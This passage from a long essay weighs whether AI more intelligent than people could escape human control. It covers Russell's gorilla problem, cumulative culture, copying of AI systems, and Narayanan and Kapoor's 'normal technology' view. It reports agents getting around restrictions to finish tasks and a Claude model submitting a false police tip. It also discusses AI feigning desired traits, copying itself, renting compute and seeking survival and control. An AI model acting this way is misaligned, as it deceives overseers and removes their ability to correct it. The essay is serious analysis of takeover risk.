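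None of this shows that agents are trying to take power from people. Getting around a restriction to finish a task is very different from seeking control of a company or a country, and Thorstad's objection applies here too. The agents may not have reasoned that access would be useful. If training rewarded them for finishing tasks, they may just have learned to persist. More training might remove this habit, but it might also teach them to persist only when nobody is checking.

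LeCun's plan to correct bad behaviour as it appears also requires developers to notice it quickly. In July a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip went into the spam folder and did little harm, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident.

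## What human control of other species shows

A male gorilla is far stronger than a man, yet people decide where gorillas may live and whether they survive. Humans, the most intelligent species, do seem to rule the others, even though the smartest people seldom rule other people. Human control of gorillas is the best-known counterexample to LeCun's second premise, that intelligence does not by itself bring power.

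Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. In a passage from *Human Compatible*, reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he notes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans. Gorillas now have, he writes, "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

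Humans can use their power over a species to protect it as well as to destroy it. Mountain gorillas fell to a few hundred in the twentieth century and now number more than 1,000, because governments and conservation groups protect them. But the gorillas had no part in that decision, and people could reverse it.

The worry is about as old as computer science. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Alan Turing, one of the field's founders, said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (Russell, 2022, *If We Succeed*). In another passage, which Russell quoted in 2019, Turing thought that even if people kept the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humanity should feel greatly humbled.

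Hinton made a similar point when he left Google in May 2023, telling CNN that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (reported by KTVZ). Russell had gone further in 2020, saying that nobody had offered even a plausible story of how people could control more intelligent machines forever (Russell and Woodson, 2020). LeCun can reply that ministers control cleverer economists, although the gap in intelligence between them is tiny compared with the gap between people and gorillas.

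### The inference from gorillas to AI

Russell puts the reasoning behind Turing's prediction in one sentence in *If We Succeed*. With its unstated step added, it runs:

1. Human intelligence gives people power over other species.
2. People will build machines that are more intelligent than people.
3. Greater intelligence would give those machines power over people in the same way.

*Conclusion:* people will have difficulty keeping power over the machines.

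LeCun accepts Russell's second step. Russell's third step, like LeCun's premise 5, extends a familiar pattern to a case that nobody has observed. Russell's conclusion is more cautious than LeCun's, because Russell concludes that people will have a problem to solve, while LeCun predicts how things will turn out.

The inference from human dominance to machine dominance requires that intelligence caused human dominance and did not merely accompany it. Humans are also the only animals that cook, but better cooking would not be a reason to fear a machine. Intelligence must also have the same effect when the more intelligent party is a machine that the less intelligent party built.

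Transpolitica lists three ways people control stronger animals: strength of numbers, cunning, and technology such as spears and tranquilliser guns. Only cunning doesn't depend on tools or other people, and it would be of little use to an unarmed man facing an angry gorilla. If intelligence gives people this control, it must do so largely through tools and groups.

### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether people are more intelligent than apes all round. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but had not been to school, so they had learned relatively little of their culture's knowledge. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average.

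Ten of the tasks were about the physical world. In one, the experimenter hid a reward under a cup and then moved the cups around. Another required a stick to reach something. The other six tasks were social, such as following someone's gaze, working out what a person was trying to do, or copying the solution to a puzzle. These are the average shares of correct responses:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
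|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a tool | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks, though the chimpanzees were much better at using the stick. Orangutans, LeCun's example of intelligence without a drive to dominate, did worst. On social tasks the children scored about twice as high as either ape, and the gap was widest in learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young humans differ from apes in their skills for learning from and communicating with other people, not in general intelligence.

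The results don't fit that conclusion neatly, because the children also did better than both apes at judging hidden causes, such as working out from a noise which container held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may specialise in understanding unseen causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts. They also mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Dogs have not gained control of other species, so social skill alone can't be enough for that.

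de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that the tests were unfair. The children sat with a parent, heard spoken instructions and dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes were alone and confined and dealt with a human. Chimpanzees in the wild have local traditions that they learn from one another, and captive apes have copied other apes accurately.

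Herrmann's team replied that most of these differences would have lowered the apes' scores on the physical tasks too. Only the experimenter's species could plausibly affect the social tasks alone, and the one study comparing human and ape demonstrators had found no difference. The children had also been shyer with strangers than the apes. But the team also said that apes are skilled social learners who often prefer to solve a problem their own way, whereas children copy the exact method. The apes' scores of 10% and 7%, the most striking result in the table, may therefore partly reflect a reluctance to imitate.

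A child of two and a half is also a long way from adulthood. Wobber (2014), in *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, compared 48 children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, the children and the apes did about equally well on physical tasks. By four, the children had moved ahead, while the apes still performed like two-year-olds. On social tasks, the children were already ahead at two, and the gap grew with age.

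The toddler results fit the idea that children use their social skills to learn everything else. They also fit the idea that people have greater general intelligence that takes several years to show, so these results alone can't settle which explanation is right.

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi defended the second idea in 2024, arguing that people can process more information of every kind than other animals, and that no single skill explains the difference. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, they reviewed earlier research on simple tasks and found that people did better on nearly all of them. They also showed mathematically that a small difference in memory capacity can produce a large difference in ability.

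A 50% increase in memory could give an animal a hundred times as many possible messages or plans. Suppose one animal can hold four items in mind, each of which could be any of ten symbols. It can tell apart 10⁴, or 10,000, different sequences. An animal that can hold six items can tell apart 10⁶, or a million.

If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, the first step of Russell's inference is fairly well supported. Carnegie Mellon University also notes a parallel with AI, where larger learning systems often perform much better. But a weakness of reviewing many different experiments is that the animals and people in them rarely had the same training or motivation.

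### Is culture a rival to intelligence?

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human success to *cumulative culture*, the knowledge and technology that build up over generations and that no one could invent alone. He argues that people are not clever enough as individuals to survive in most of the places where they live.

Some of his best evidence comes from explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died beside Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived well. The explorers had been eating flour made from nardoo, a fern that can destroy vitamin B1 in the body unless it is prepared properly. They apparently missed some of the steps the Yandruwandha used to prepare it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

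People can also lose knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit group in north-west Greenland. For about forty years the group had no kayaks or bows, although its members needed both and were as intelligent as their grandparents. They relearned how to make them when Inuit from Baffin Island came to live among them.

Even conquest doesn't require a gap in intelligence. In 1835 about 900 Māori, many of them with guns, invaded the Chatham Islands east of New Zealand. They killed hundreds of the Moriori who lived there and enslaved the rest. The two peoples had shared ancestors only a few centuries earlier. The Māori won because they had guns and were willing to use them, whereas the Moriori had renounced war.

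Human prehistory fits Henrich's account too. People have had brains of about the modern size for roughly 300,000 years but have farmed for only about 12,000. For the other 96% of that time, they lived in small groups and had little control over their food supply, disease or the weather. Even so, hunters probably helped to wipe out many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas. But an observer 100,000 years ago would have had little reason to expect that the survival of gorillas would one day depend on humans.

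However, apes don't acquire human culture when they have access to it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua learned to eat with a spoon and obey many spoken requests, and the boy began to imitate her food calls, but she never learned to speak.

A simple model shows how culture can depend on a difference in intelligence. Suppose a group invents n new techniques in each generation, and its children learn a fraction f of the techniques their parents knew. The number of techniques will settle at n/(1 − f). If n is 2, the group will end up with 4 techniques if children learn half of what their parents know, 20 if they learn 90%, and 200 if they learn 99%. Doubling n would only double the total, so a modest improvement in learning can matter much more than greater inventiveness.

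Intelligence as defined here includes learning, which is LeCun's own favourite description of it. Intelligence can therefore explain human power even though most of that power came from culture, because people built up a culture that gorillas could not by being better at learning. Henrich's account still refutes the cruder idea that people dominate because each of them can outwit an animal. It also supports the modest form of premise 2, because people had the intelligence for hundreds of thousands of years before it brought them much power.

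That long delay isn't reassuring about AI, because language models start with much of what people have written down and don't have to build their own culture from nothing. Hinton says in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* that when one of thousands of digital agents learns something, all the others can know it instantly. In the model, that would put f close to 1. Copies of one system could also cooperate on a scale that took people millennia to reach.

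But AI systems would share this culture with people. People can use a vaccine or a security program that an AI system designed, whereas gorillas can't use a tranquilliser gun. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider this important because they trace human power to technology, not intelligence. Henrich's account also implies that a single machine cleverer than any one person would not have humanity's advantage over gorillas, because it would face billions of people with their accumulated knowledge and tools, unless it could draw on the same resources.

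### People build AI

The best objection to Russell's third step is that people have far more control over AI than gorillas ever had over early humans. People design AI systems, choose what they learn, test them before release and own the computers they run on. People also start in charge of the weapons, the money and the electricity supply, whereas gorillas never controlled anything that early humans needed. LeCun relies on this objection when he says that people will choose machines' goals.

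Breeding experiments show how much people can change another species without understanding the genetic details. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from a fur farm, allowing only the tamest in each generation to have young. Within a few decades most of the foxes in this line sought out human company, though Belyaev did not know which genes he was changing.

His method depended on being able to tell which foxes were tame. A fox that disliked people could not work out that acting friendly would save it from being killed for its fur, but a superhuman AI system could work out that feigning the traits its developers wanted would protect it. Breeders have always been more intelligent than the animals they bred, so their success is weak evidence about whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves.

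Russell also responds that human design of AI is part of the problem, because he expects the dangerous objectives to be ones that "we ourselves have inserted". Gorillas did not give early humans an instruction that was then carried out too well, but they also had no chance to correct early humans. Their fate is therefore not evidence against LeCun's view that people can change a machine's goals when problems appear.

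Human evolution gives one reason to doubt that designers will get what they select for. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but their descendants now use contraception. A process that selects for one result can therefore produce minds that pursue another. AI developers have a great advantage over natural selection because they can look ahead and change their method when they see it going wrong, but they also have far less time.

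Hinton fears that selection could replace human design in shaping AI systems. He told The Spectator that among several very capable AI systems, the one that made the most copies of itself would win, and that being nice to people might not help it do so. Since people now decide which systems to copy, this becomes realistic only if systems can copy themselves without permission and find computers to run on.

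Parents are perhaps the closest human equivalent to AI developers, because they make and train minds that are sometimes cleverer than their own. Parents and children usually get along, but parents do not expect to direct their children forever, and many depend on their children's goodwill in old age.

### Mothers, pets and parasites

Hinton knows of one exception to his rule, a baby's control of its mother. In 2023 he gave The Spectator three reasons not to take much comfort from it: evolution has made the baby's crying hard for the mother to bear, she cares about the baby's welfare, and the gap in intelligence between them is smaller than the one between AI and people will be.

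Two years later, at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed using this exception as a model for AI. He said that intelligent AI systems would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Because people would not be able to dominate such systems, he argued, developers should give them something like maternal instincts. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expected most of these systems to keep the instinct even if they could remove it, because they would not want people to die.

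That last idea is a sensible use of the theory that machines will protect their goals. If a system really cares about people, it will protect that goal too. But it would equally protect a faulty version, such as care for people's safety with no respect for their freedom. Hinton has not explained how to build the instinct. He thinks it is possible because evolution did it, over millions of years in which mothers who neglected their young left fewer descendants.

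LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of his own objective-driven AI. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that LeCun wants to build in guardrails such as subservience to humans and empathy, along with many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. These would be the machine's equivalent of instincts. LeCun pointed out that parental instincts also lead people and many other animals to look after helpless or cute creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat.

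Despite their public quarrel, the two men both want safety to come from dispositions that designers build in. They differ over who would be in charge. A good mother picks up her baby when it cries, but she also overrules it when she takes scissors away or puts it to bed against its will. If AI treated people this way, people might be safe and well cared for, but LeCun's conclusion that AI will remain under human direction would be false. His own two guardrails could conflict in the same way, because an empathetic machine would refuse an order that would badly hurt the person giving it, while a subservient one would carry it out.

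LeCun's remark about cute animals is less encouraging than he intends. Human tenderness towards other species, a spillover from parental instinct, is real but very uneven. People spend large sums on a sick cat but eat lambs, which are just as appealing. A similar spillover in AI would therefore be a poor substitute for a disposition to care about people that developers had built in from the start.

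Pets get much of what they want without having much power, so they are not a second exception to Hinton's rule. A cat can make its owner get up at five in the morning, buy its food and take it to the vet, but only because the owner is fond of it. The owner decides whether the cat may go outside, whether it will have kittens and, often, when it will die.

Parasites are a more serious challenge. The Spectator quotes Hinton as saying that the virus that causes Covid disrupts people's lives but is "not in charge" because it makes no decisions. That answer doesn't cover every parasite. One kind of fungus in tropical forests has no brain, yet it controls the carpenter ants it infects, making them leave their nest, climb a plant and clamp their jaws onto a leaf or twig. The ants die there, and the fungus grows out of their bodies and scatters spores.

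This supports LeCun's view, at least in principle. A simple mechanism can control a more sophisticated creature if it works from inside and in just the right place, which is roughly what he wants a guardrail to do. But the fungus produces only a few fixed actions in a few kinds of ant. It also evolved through an enormous number of failures, none of which endangered the fungus as a whole. Designers of a guardrail for superhuman AI might not get many attempts, and the AI might study the guardrail and look for ways around it. People have used their intelligence against parasites in a similar way. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone before doctors who understood how it spread eradicated it.

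### A single case

Humans are the only species that has gained power over nearly all the others, so Russell's first step rests on one example. Among other animals, intelligence is a poor guide to which have power. Chimpanzees are among the most intelligent animals, but leopards sometimes kill and eat them. Elephants are safe from most predators mainly because of their size. Rats have spread over most of the world, while orangutans, which are probably more intelligent, survive on two islands.

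Humans are the only case, so it is hard to separate the effect of intelligence from that of other unusual human traits, such as language, skilful hands, long lives and an exceptional willingness to cooperate with strangers. Some of these may be products of intelligence, but others made intelligence useful in the first place. Dolphins can't make fire or metal tools, however clever they are. An AI system without robots would lack hands too, although it could pay or persuade people to act for it.

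People have tamed, confined or wiped out many species, but these cases provide few independent tests of whether intelligence brings power, because people were the dominant party every time. The extinction of the Neanderthals after modern humans spread into Europe is hard to treat as a separate test, because Neanderthal brains were about as large as modern ones and researchers still disagree about whether the newcomers were more intelligent, more numerous or better connected.

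One case is still enough to refute the claim that intelligence has nothing to do with power, just as LeCun's example of ordinary offices refutes the opposite extreme. But predicting from one case requires a theory of why it happened. The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 had such a theory, so they could be confident about the next bomb after a single explosion. Nobody has such a theory of how intelligence turns into power, so the fate of the gorillas is a reason to take the risk from AI seriously but cannot show how large that risk is.

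## Whether differences among people are a guide to AI

LeCun's fifth premise is that what holds among people will also hold between people and AI. The fate of the gorillas is a single case involving a huge gap in intelligence. Records of politicians and managers supply thousands of cases, but the people in them differ much less in intelligence, so LeCun needs the pattern in those records to continue far beyond the range anyone has measured.

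### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about superhuman AI for more than twenty years, argued in 2008 that people overestimate how widely human intelligence varies. They imagine a scale from the village idiot to Einstein. On a scale that also included mice, chimpanzees and every machine anyone might build, he thought, the two men would be at almost the same point. Bostrom drew such a scale in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought AI might look unimpressive for years while below the human range and then pass from the village idiot to Einstein quite quickly.

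Anatomy gives this some support. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, while most adult human brains are within about a fifth of the average size. If Yudkowsky is right, LeCun's evidence covers a very small part of the range of intelligence. Similarly, a scientist who had studied water only between 20 and 30 degrees Celsius would find that warming it makes little difference, and would not know that it boils at 100.

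The stretch is shorter for some tasks than for others. In chess, both people and programs have ratings. A club beginner might be rated 1,000, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The best programs are rated about 3,600, though their ratings come mainly from games against other programs. On this scale, the gap between the beginner and Carlsen is more than twice the gap between Carlsen and the best program. Machines also took decades to cross the human range. Programs could beat beginners in the 1950s, but none beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

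A chess program rated 700 Elo points above Magnus Carlsen should score about 98% of the available points in games against him. A machine that is not far beyond the human range can therefore win nearly every direct contest.

### What a narrow range conceals

The correction for range restriction, which researchers use when the people in a study are too alike, gives a rough idea of what a wider range could do. Let r be the correlation between intelligence and power among people, and let u be the factor by which the spread of intelligence grows. The new correlation, r′, is

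r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.3 means that differences in intelligence account for 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in power, while charm, family, luck and everything else account for the other 91%. If the spread of intelligence becomes ten times as wide and nothing else changes, the contribution of intelligence grows a hundredfold, from 0.09 to 9, while the rest stays at 0.91. Intelligence then accounts for 9 parts in 9.91, or 91% of the variation, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.95.

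The table also includes a starting correlation of 0.2, which is closer to the Swedish figures.

| Spread of intelligence | Correlation if r = 0.2 | Correlation if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| As among people | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Twice as wide | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Five times as wide | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Ten times as wide | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Even if the correlation is weak among people, intelligence could therefore decide almost everything in a more varied population. This weakens the argument that clever machines would be harmless because clever people have had only modest success. But the figure of 0.95 is not a forecast, because the tenfold spread is arbitrary and the formula makes assumptions that critics on both sides reject.

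One assumption is that each extra step in intelligence adds as much power as the last. In the earlier example, test scores correlate 0.3 with an index of political success, and a person needs 4.26 on the index to rule. Suppose a machine could compete on the same terms and was 20 standard deviations above the average person in intelligence. If the assumption holds, its expected place on the index is 6, and its chance of reaching 4.26 is about 97%. If extra intelligence stops helping at four standard deviations, an IQ of 160, the machine's chance is 1 in 1,500, the same as for a person with that IQ.

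Both versions fit the human data equally well because hardly anybody has an IQ above 160, so more research on politicians wouldn't settle which is right. Sceptics expect the line to flatten or even bend down, as Simonton's theory predicts it does for leaders whose intelligence is too far above their group's. People who fear AI expect it to steepen, as it apparently did when one lineage of apes became good enough at learning to build up a culture.

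The formula also depends on one scale fitting both people and machines. A single score describes a person fairly well because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who is good at verbal puzzles is usually better than average at spatial ones too, and an employer can guess that a candidate with an engineering degree can learn the company's accounts software. Machines' abilities go together much less closely.

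### An AI that proves theorems but can't drive everywhere

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is an extreme example. Mathematicians had failed for 167 years to prove the hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the communities behind Lean, a computer language for checking proofs, have verified it. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who said that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035.

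Alexandr Wang responded with both praise and a warning. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The "1000x" can't be a measurement, but "in every field" has a clear meaning, and LeCun's remarks that week were about the same point.

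LeCun's joke about a funny sort of superintelligence was a reply to Elon Musk, who had welcomed everyone to the singularity, although Imperatrice set it beside Wang's post. According to the Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026), LeCun wrote that he had just learned that superintelligence exists, even though there are no Level 5 cars, which could drive themselves anywhere in any conditions. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun added that robots cannot come close to what an eight-year-old does without any training, and suggested that they compare badly with cats too.

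Musk was a good target because he had once been confident that Tesla's cars would reach Level 5 by 2021. Andhrajyothy notes that the company's latest, the Cybercab, is still at Level 4, which means it drives itself only in certain places and conditions. But a car that needs no driver in part of a city is already much more capable than one that cannot drive itself at all.

LeCun is right that we can infer little about a machine's other abilities from its mathematical brilliance, though we could infer quite a lot about a person's. Anyone who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could presumably also pass a driving test and follow a newspaper article about an election. The ways people usually judge a clever colleague are therefore unreliable with AI, which weakens LeCun's comparison with human staff as much as it weakens Musk's announcement.

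The unevenness of AI's abilities is also only partly reassuring. To gain power, a system might need only to break into computers, make money and win people over, and it could be superhuman at those while still being bad at driving or folding laundry.

Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should carry over to "anything you can definitely test", which suggests that AI will improve fastest at such tasks. A program can check a proof quickly and conclusively, so an AI can practise on millions of them. Holding a political coalition together takes years, and historians disagree afterwards about who did it well. On this account, AI should develop political skill late, which supports LeCun's argument. But some ways of gaining power, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software, can also be tested quickly and clearly. Yudkowsky's main worry is that the same is true of improving AI itself.

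### Copies and power cables

The range restriction formula assumes that nothing changes except the spread of intelligence. With AI, much else would change, and other differences between groups can even reverse a pattern found within one group. For example, large dog breeds die younger than small ones, even though large mammal species such as elephants live much longer than small ones such as mice.

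The most obvious difference between AI systems and clever people is that developers can copy AI systems. The smartest people rarely rule partly because there are so few of them. In the example country, about 320 people had an IQ of 160 or more, each had roughly a 1-in-1,500 chance of ruling, and there were 100 places. Suppose a developer ran a million copies of a system with the same chance, and each copy's chance was independent of the others. About 670 copies would reach the standard that only 100 people reach, so machines would take most of the places. This is not a forecast, and no country lets software stand for office. But LeCun's first premise depends a good deal on very smart people being rare, and AI systems need not be rare, because people can copy them.

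Copies of an AI need no sleep, weekends or holidays. In a week of 168 hours, 10,000 of them could do as many hours as 42,000 people who work 40 hours each. If they also worked ten times as fast, they would match 420,000 people, a workforce not much smaller than the British civil service. But speed helps less when work has to wait for things like signatures, deliveries and test results. If waiting takes up a fifth of a project, doing everything else ten times as fast finishes the project only 3.6 times as fast, and even infinite speed would finish it only five times as fast.

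Hinton points out that copies of an AI can instantly share what they learn. But a mistake or a hidden malicious instruction can spread just as quickly, and supervisors can read any files the copies share. Copies may also coordinate better than people because they don't compete for promotion, which makes them more useful to their owner if they obey and more dangerous if they don't.

However, AI systems depend on things that a clever person can do without. Lenin spent much of his exile plotting in rented rooms and public libraries. A leading AI model needs specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. A server with eight of them can draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly 500 times as much power as a human brain, although it serves many users at once. People can find these machines, count them and unplug them. Being able to unplug them protects people as long as the system can't rent computers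 elsewhere and hospitals, banks and power stations could cope without it for a few days.

A system also needs permission to act. It can move money only if a bank accepts its instructions, and it can change a company's records only if somebody has given it access. These limits would apply to a superhuman system as much as to a less intelligent one, but they depend on the security that enforces them. AI agents got around several such limits in 2026.

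Finally, AI systems, unlike employees, have owners who may switch them off, retrain them or sell them. Ownership limits a system, but it also gives the system use of the owner's money, lawyers and customers. An owner who earns a billion dollars a month from a system will be slow to turn it off. Some owners might also use AI to gain power over everybody else. LeCun's conclusion that AI will remain under human direction would then be correct, but everyone except the owners would still have reason to worry.

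### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think these outside limits matter more than any gain in intelligence. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a new species. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

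They separate capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which they treat as the ability to change one's environment. A system might be able to design an excellent bridge, but it can't build it until people supply the land, the steel and the planning permission. People who warn about superhuman AI often move from capability to power without explaining the step. Narayanan said in a podcast interview that power belongs to the AI system and its environment together, and "that environment is something that we control" (Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025)). The New York Times titled its October 2026 interview with him "Intelligence Isn't Power".

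Radiology is one of their examples. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, note that the profession is now forecast to grow for decades. He doesn't attribute this to radiologists doing anything better than AI. Hospitals want somebody to talk to surgeons, take responsibility and decide what to do about an odd result, so AI didn't replace radiologists by being better at reading scans. The case is about jobs, not power over people, but it is a good warning against assuming that the most capable party takes over.

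Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument draws on human history. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that human intelligence is special because people have mastered tools, not because of their biology. Since AI is also a tool, they conclude that improvements in AI will often improve human abilities. A superhuman AI should therefore be matched against a team of trained people who use AI themselves.

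This is a better defence of LeCun's conclusion than his usual one because it doesn't depend on the example of Einstein or on the claim that machines will have no unwelcome aims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They would rely on ordinary methods that banks and airlines use, such as audits, monitoring and giving each program access only to what it needs. LeCun wants guardrails inside the machine's objectives, so the two approaches could be used together, and one could still work if the other failed.

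However, LeCun can't simply adopt Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because he assumes that AI will surpass people in every domain. They call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and they describe a future with very advanced AI but no superintelligence of that kind. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully think about factories but not about computers. LeCun's argument is mostly about what comes after the period they describe, and they say they don't know what that will be.

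Their argument is also partly advice, since they write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems. People control the environment in that they own the banks and data centres, but this control is divided among thousands of companies and nearly 200 governments. Some will give AI systems more access than others do because it is profitable, so even if everyone should keep a limit, some may not. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment is largely about people handing over control of the environment themselves, through a series of decisions that each seem sensible.

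### Diminishing returns

A second reason to doubt that power would keep pace with intelligence is that each gain may bring less than the one before. Thorstad makes this case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), where he questions whether AI could improve itself ever faster until it was far beyond people. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. By one estimate he uses, keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear improvement in tasks such as chess and weather prediction.

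Narayanan's slides give three reasons why more computation might stop helping:

- In chess the limit on people is computational. They can't examine enough moves, so a faster machine beats them.
- In writing the limit is intrinsic. An essay can be only so clear, and good writers already come fairly close.
- In medical research the limit is knowledge. Nobody can deduce whether a new drug works without giving it to patients and waiting.

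He argues that most tasks aren't like chess. Weather forecasting shows how strict limits other than intelligence can be. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times as accurately gives less than a week of extra warning, however clever the forecaster is.

But returns can diminish on a scale of performance without diminishing in a contest. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 60 points to a chess program's rating. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, add 600 points. Adding another 600 requires a further thousandfold increase, so the returns on computing power diminish steeply. Yet the first 600 points are enough to raise the program's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 97%, if the opponent doesn't improve too.

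Power often depends on doing better than somebody else, so Thorstad's evidence is quite compatible with a machine gaining it. The machine's chances depend heavily on how it seeks power. Someone plotting a coup has to know whether the generals will join in, and thinking can't replace asking them, which might get him arrested. A trader, by contrast, can repeat the same small bet thousands of times. A casino gets rich by keeping less than 3% of what gamblers stake at a European roulette table, but nobody would stake their life on one spin with so small an advantage. A slight advantage in judgement might therefore make a machine rich long before it made seizing power worth the risk.

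### People with AI against AI

Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI soon transforms the world. In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote from his long reply to them, he argues that people acquired their abilities on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded doing as well as possible at modern tasks such as forecasting. He sees no reason to think that evolution happened to stop at the limit of what is possible.

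Narayanan and Kapoor answered that Alexander had missed their point, because they don't think biology sets the limit on human ability. They asked whether he thought they believed a time traveller from the savanna could predict an election. Their answer is fair, but it only shifts the disagreement to tools. Tools have certainly raised what people can do, but Alexander can still ask what a person adds once the tool is better than its user at every part of the job.

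For some years, people and computers together played better chess than computers alone, but they no longer do. After Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted a form of the game in which people play with a computer's help. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an open tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. They won because they were good at deciding which program to trust in each position. Today's programs are so strong that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move.

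*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* makes the same point about work in general. When machines replaced muscles, people turned to work that needed brains, but it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced brains as well. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that test results can mislead and that careful industries adopt new tools slowly, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change what it means to be human. Slow adoption supports their view while it lasts, but it doesn't tell us who will be in charge once adoption is complete.

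They could reply that a person can keep control without adding any skill. A passenger who cannot fly a plane still chooses the destination, as long as she can tell where the plane is going. But a person who relies on AI to defend her against other AI has to trust her own system. She is like the manager in Aghion and Tirole who has been left behind by her staff and whose results depend on their aims. If the same developer made her system and the one she fears, the two may also share the same faults. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, proposes giving everyone superintelligence to keep power in balance, according to Giella. This would make it harder for a single owner to dominate, but it would help people against AI itself only if most of those systems served their users' interests.

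Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. They don't expect even this to produce superintelligence, because a better technical design wouldn't remove the limits outside the machine. Wang, who fears losing control, describes those limits in much the same way. He wrote that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research and that the remaining obstacles are know-how in particular fields, "plumbing, and experimentation" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, wrote in 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement and still had many basic problems to solve. They also expect most of the obstacles outside the machine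 to remain for decades, while Wang expects people to remove them unless they decide not to.

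## What more capable AI systems gain in persuasion, bargaining and forecasting

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that experiments can test, meant to show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. The first, which Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, was that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were especially confident that this would hold for teams of people and for people with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act "against their own self-interest".

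They think that forecasting and persuasion, unlike chess, depend so much on chance that people are already about as good at them as anyone could be. If so, even superhuman AI would be only slightly better than people at two skills that matter to almost anyone seeking power, which would support LeCun's defence about ability.

### Model size and persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

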